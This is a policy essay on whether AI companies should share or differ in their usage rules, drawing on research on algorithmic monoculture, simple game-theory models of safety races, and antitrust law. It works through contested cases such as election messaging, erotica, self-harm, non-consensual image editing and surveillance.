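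A shared list spreads its mistakes to every company that uses it. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, wrongly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list of abuse images. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all. Douek adds that joint decisions are harder to trace to anyone and look more legitimate than they are. Large companies also set standards for small ones that can't afford to develop their own. And the public may think that several companies independently reached the same conclusion when one decided and the others copied it.

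MLCommons isn't a content cartel in this sense, because it publishes its list and doesn't require anyone to ban anything. A private agreement among the four main AI companies to refuse all erotica would be much closer to one.

Cooperation can also protect speech. Supporters of Islamic State spread propaganda on JustPaste.it, a website that a young Polish man ran alone. He had no good way to moderate posts in Arabic. One option was to remove all Arabic posts, but the shared terrorism database gave him a less drastic option. Douek therefore supports cooperation, with independent oversight, when content is illegal, fairly easy to define and impractical for small companies to detect alone. If content is legal and people disagree about it, she thinks each platform should make its own rule and defend it in public.

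### When every supplier says no

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of their work is about hiring, but some of it applies to moderation filters.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every decision-maker fails the same people. The measure divides the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three AI companies each wrongly refuse 10% of users. If their errors are independent, all three refuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of users, or one in a thousand. If they share a filter that refuses the same people each time, each company's error rate is still 10%, but all three refuse the same one in ten users, and the measure is 0.1/0.001 = 100.

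Bommasani and colleagues argue that this matters because being turned away everywhere is a serious harm, while being turned away once usually isn't. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one. Errors can also coincide without any agreement. Nearly every filter that Chance and Chang tested did worse than random guessing on posts containing an anti-Black slur, so a Black writer who reclaims the word may gain little by switching.

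Monoculture can also make decisions worse overall. In the model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rely on its own judgment or on a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, whose errors have already affected the first choice. With its own judgment, it would have assessed the remaining candidates itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly natural conditions, each firm can gain by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

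This result doesn't apply directly to AI companies' rules, because one company's refusal doesn't change which requests are left for the others. But independent judgments still contain information that a shared rule discards.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. This is a good reply about hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of chatbot answers isn't fixed, so refusing a novelist doesn't free up an answer for somebody else. They accept that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would get jobs if the algorithms differed. Moderation filters work this way, so the worry about exclusion is stronger for them than for employers.

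Hedden and Raghavan also give a reason to value variety that is unrelated to exclusion. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each person picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone could see all the earlier results, a run of bad luck sometimes made everyone abandon the better option permanently. This happened less often when people were split into groups that couldn't see one another's results. Similarly, if every AI company had kept its ban on campaigning, nobody would find out what happens without one. Anthropic's looser rule may now produce that evidence, if the company publishes it, but voters did not agree to take part in the experiment.

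### What inconsistent rules cost

The most serious objection to variety is that misuse moves to the most lenient supplier. Douek describes how Islamic State accounts moved from the messaging app Telegram to Riot, and then to TamTam, as each app removed them. But these were organised groups with strong motives. A teenager whom one chatbot refuses may give up, so the example doesn't show how much ordinary misuse would move.

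Strict companies may also lose business. Klyman suggests that developers who want many commercial customers may avoid usage policies, since a customer's cautious legal department could recommend a model without restrictions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes a scenario in which two rivals consider a joint standard against abuse. If one company enforces it and the other quietly doesn't, the second gains the profitable borderline customers along with the malicious ones, and the danger to the world stays high. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't show how strong it is. Anthropic did lose a real customer when the Pentagon replaced it, though the pressure came more from the Pentagon than from a competitor's lower standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the general result as a collective action problem,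 in which every company spends less on safety than it would like.

Users also struggle to predict the rules. As Klyman points out, one person may use a voice assistant, a search engine's summaries and a separate chatbot in the same day, each under a different policy, and may break one by accident. The problem is harder for cloud companies that resell several developers' models. A reseller that wanted one policy for all its models would have to apply the strictest developer's rule in every category.

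A rule that only one or two companies have is probably also weaker, because few developers will collect the examples needed to train a model to refuse what it forbids. And when companies define harms differently, a buyer can't tell whether a filter scores higher because it is better or because it uses an easier definition. Klyman concludes that companies should seek consensus and make their policies work together where they can, but not that every policy should be the same.

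### Three small games

Game theory helps separate these complaints because they don't all have the same structure. In the first game, companies A and B each decide whether to forbid a dangerous use, such as designing weapons. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B forbids | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| **A forbids** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A permits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B forbids the use, A gets 3 by permitting it and 2 by forbidding it. If B permits it, A gets 1 by permitting it and 0 by forbidding it. Permitting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both permit the use and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both forbade it.

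Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which can make the better outcome possible. Suppose each company forbids the use until the other permits it, and then permits it forever. A company that breaks the ban gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, its total loss is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). The loss is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least one half, so companies that care enough about the future can keep the ban without a formal agreement.

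Companies that keep to a shared limit do have to notice when a rival breaks it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI when going too fast risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. Rivals can monitor usage policies more easily than secret models, but private exceptions for governments are no easier to monitor.

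The payoffs may also be too optimistic. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn only 1 each. Safety is worthwhile only because an unsafe player risks losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is that risk. Safety gives the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above 9/68, or about 13%. If the victims are all outsiders, *p* might be close to zero for the companies. Both companies would then prefer to permit the use, and they could not solve the problem by agreement because neither would want one.

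In the second game, two companies each label general wrongdoing either "misconduct" or "illicit". If the labels match, customers can easily compare and combine the two filters, and each company gets 2. If not, each gets 0. Companies that choose at random will match half the time and average 1, so a standard that tells them which label to use doubles their payoff. Nobody has to enforce it, because a company that abandoned the shared label would fall from 2 to 0. Even if relabelling its data cost one company 0.5, it would still get 1.5. Amazon and OpenAI haven't settled on one label, which suggests that the real gain is smaller than in the game or that relabelling costs more.

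The third game is about taste. Of 100 users, 60 want a chatbot that never writes sexual scenes and 40 want one that will. If both companies adopt the majority's rule, 60 users get what they want, but all 100 do if each company adopts a different rule. One company could also satisfy everyone by offering a setting, so users need a choice of rules more than they need several companies.

| Game | Result if the companies differ | Result if they match |
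|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uses | 3 in total | 4 if both forbid, 2 if both permit |
| Names | 0 in total | 4 in total |
| Taste | 100 users satisfied | 60 users satisfied |

A difference between two published lists isn't enough to tell healthy pluralism from a failure to coordinate, because the policies would read the same in either case. For example, OpenAI forbids honest campaigning at scale, and Anthropic allows it. If AI-written messages manipulate voters even when every word is true, the harm falls on people who never chose Claude, OpenAI gives up customers without protecting those people, and both companies should forbid such campaigning. If the messages merely inform voters, campaigns that want help can use Claude, OpenAI can stay out of politics if it likes, and a common ban would only take away something useful.

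### What decides between the verdicts

Who bears the harm matters most, and the third game includes only the effects on users. If each of the 40 users who want the permissive rule harmed an outsider as much as the rule benefited them, having two rules would be worth 100 − 40 = 60, no better than having one.

Variety also helps only people who can see the rules and leave. If ten of those 40 users have to use whatever their employer bought, two rules satisfy 90 people, not 100. Others may never realise they have a reason to leave. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that search engines leave users more choice than chatbots do. Someone who dislikes the first search result can scroll down to others, but someone who gets a refusal has no other results to look at.

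The most lenient supplier sometimes determines the outcome for everyone. For example, misuse might be spread evenly over ten suppliers, nine of which forbid it. If everyone they refuse moves to the tenth, the ban achieves nothing. If only one in five moves, the tenth supplier keeps its original 10% of the misuse and gains another 18%, so the total falls by 72%. Strictness by some companies therefore helps a lot against casual misuse and much less against determined people. It helps least when a single success would be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon.

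These conditions show whether the companies need a common rule, but not what it should be. Two companies could coordinate on a bad one.

### The contested cases

Gambling mainly harms gamblers, who can go elsewhere, so OpenAI can ban it even if no other company does. Cheating at school also harms honest classmates, and a student needs only one lenient chatbot to write an essay, so it helps that all four companies' rules cover much of this cheating.

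In cases of self-harm, the user is the one mostly hurt, but a person in crisis is in no state to compare companies' policies and can get a method from a single permissive chatbot. Companies should therefore share a minimum rule on methods, but they can differ in how they discuss assisted dying.

A false polling date generated by a chatbot hurts voters who never used the chatbot, so companies need a common ban on that kind of deception. Current evidence on persuasion supports letting companies set different rules for honest campaigning, although more persuasive models could change that.

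**Hate and insults.** A hateful leaflet harms people other than the user once someone publishes it, and one lenient model can write thousands. But platforms have much control over what people then see, so AI companies have less need to agree on hateful content. They can also differ on rude jokes for a wedding, which are a matter of taste.

Explicit scenes between fictional, consenting adults are the clearest case for letting companies set different rules. Editing a photograph to undress a real person is among the clearest cases for a ban shared by all companies, because it harms someone other than the user and one lenient company can produce millions of images, as the Grok scandal showed.

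People under government surveillance aren't the AI company's customers, often can't see the contract, and can't opt out. The government needs only one willing supplier. A common rule on surveillance and military use is therefore badly needed, but people who put national defence first would want a more permissive one than Anthropic does.

### A few similar companies

Someone might object that choosing among four large American companies isn't real pluralism. That objection had a lot of truth in early 2024. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) found vague rules on disinformation and hate in the policies of all six chatbots they studied, so a user who disliked vague rules couldn't avoid them by switching among those chatbots. The rules on hate also seemed stricter than those of social media platforms, even though a chatbot's answer goes to one person,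 not the public.

AI products can also give different answers but omit the same things. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) examined which brands AI systems recommend to shoppers. Different companies' systems recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same ones, perhaps because they draw on the same web pages. Something similar could happen with political opinions or minority dialects, and comparing usage policies would not reveal it.

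The rules have moved apart since 2024. Anthropic now names the attributes that its hate rules protect and allows honest campaigning, while the usage policy for Grok has no hate clause. Bommasani and colleagues locate the harm in every company refusing the same user, so the number of companies also matters less than whether at least one will serve that user. Three of the four policies appear to allow the council candidate's message about the bus route. The novelist has fewer options for the explicit scene than the policies suggest, because ChatGPT still restricts it even though OpenAI's policy doesn't forbid it. Downloadable models give more choice to people with the skill and equipment to run them. The objection therefore holds only for some requests, which have to be identified case by case.

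### The authority to decide

A deeper objection is that nobody gave these companies the right to make the rules. Klyman notes that developers write their policies themselves, that large customers can negotiate different terms while individuals can't, and that no democratic process chose technology companies to decide what AI may produce. Groups with few advocates are the least likely to persuade a company that their content is acceptable. When policies differ, people can switch companies but still have no say in the rules, and if every company adopted the same policy, they would lose that option too.

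Companies don't need much authority for most of what they do, though the objection is right that neither variety nor agreement confers it. A bookshop doesn't need a mandate from voters to leave a novel off its shelves, but it would need one to stop every other shop from selling the book. An AI company that refuses to write erotica is like the bookshop as long as other suppliers exist. If all the main suppliers agreed to refuse, the effect would be close to that of a law that no legislature had passed, and they would owe the public a much better justification than a company that refused alone.

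The way the companies reach the agreement could provide some of that justification. Douek recommends basing shared rules on international human rights norms, letting independent experts audit the results, and giving people a single appeal that corrects a joint mistake everywhere. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public consultations don't go nearly that far, since the companies themselves decided which suggestions to accept.

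### Antitrust law and legislation

Antitrust law may stop competitors from agreeing even on a good rule. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to sell a service could be such an agreement. Good intentions aren't a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court ruled that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

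A current lawsuit may test how far this reaches. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later four consumers sued the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. The case concerns the speed of development, not forbidden uses, but a joint ban on campaign messages would also be an agreement among competitors to offer customers less.

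Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters telling companies whether a particular plan is likely to raise antitrust concerns. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted only a handful of anonymous experts, so their answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how widely each view is held. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

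A narrower proposal would cover only information sharing. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt AI labs that share information about threats. This could help companies recognise malicious users who move from one service to another, without committing the companies to the same bans.

Under existing law, companies can adopt a shared vocabulary with relatively little legal risk because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns within the current rules. Each company may also read a competitor's published policy and independently decide to copy it, since the Sherman Act forbids agreements but not imitation. In the first game, such copying may be enough to keep a ban in place among companies that care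 about the future.

Where it isn't enough, legislation has large advantages. A law binds the most lenient supplier along with the others, doesn't require competitors to make a deal, and is made by people voters can remove. The European Union's new ban on tools that digitally undress people is an example. But a law applies only within its jurisdiction, takes years to pass and can itself be unjust, as some bans on protests are. Large companies may also lobby for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

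In the United States, the First Amendment would block most laws against honest campaigning or against erotica about fictional adults. Variety among companies' rules does the most good in those cases, so the lack of a common law is less of a loss than it seems. Surveillance is a harder case because the people being watched need a common rule more than anyone, but the government that would have to write it is also the customer for surveillance.
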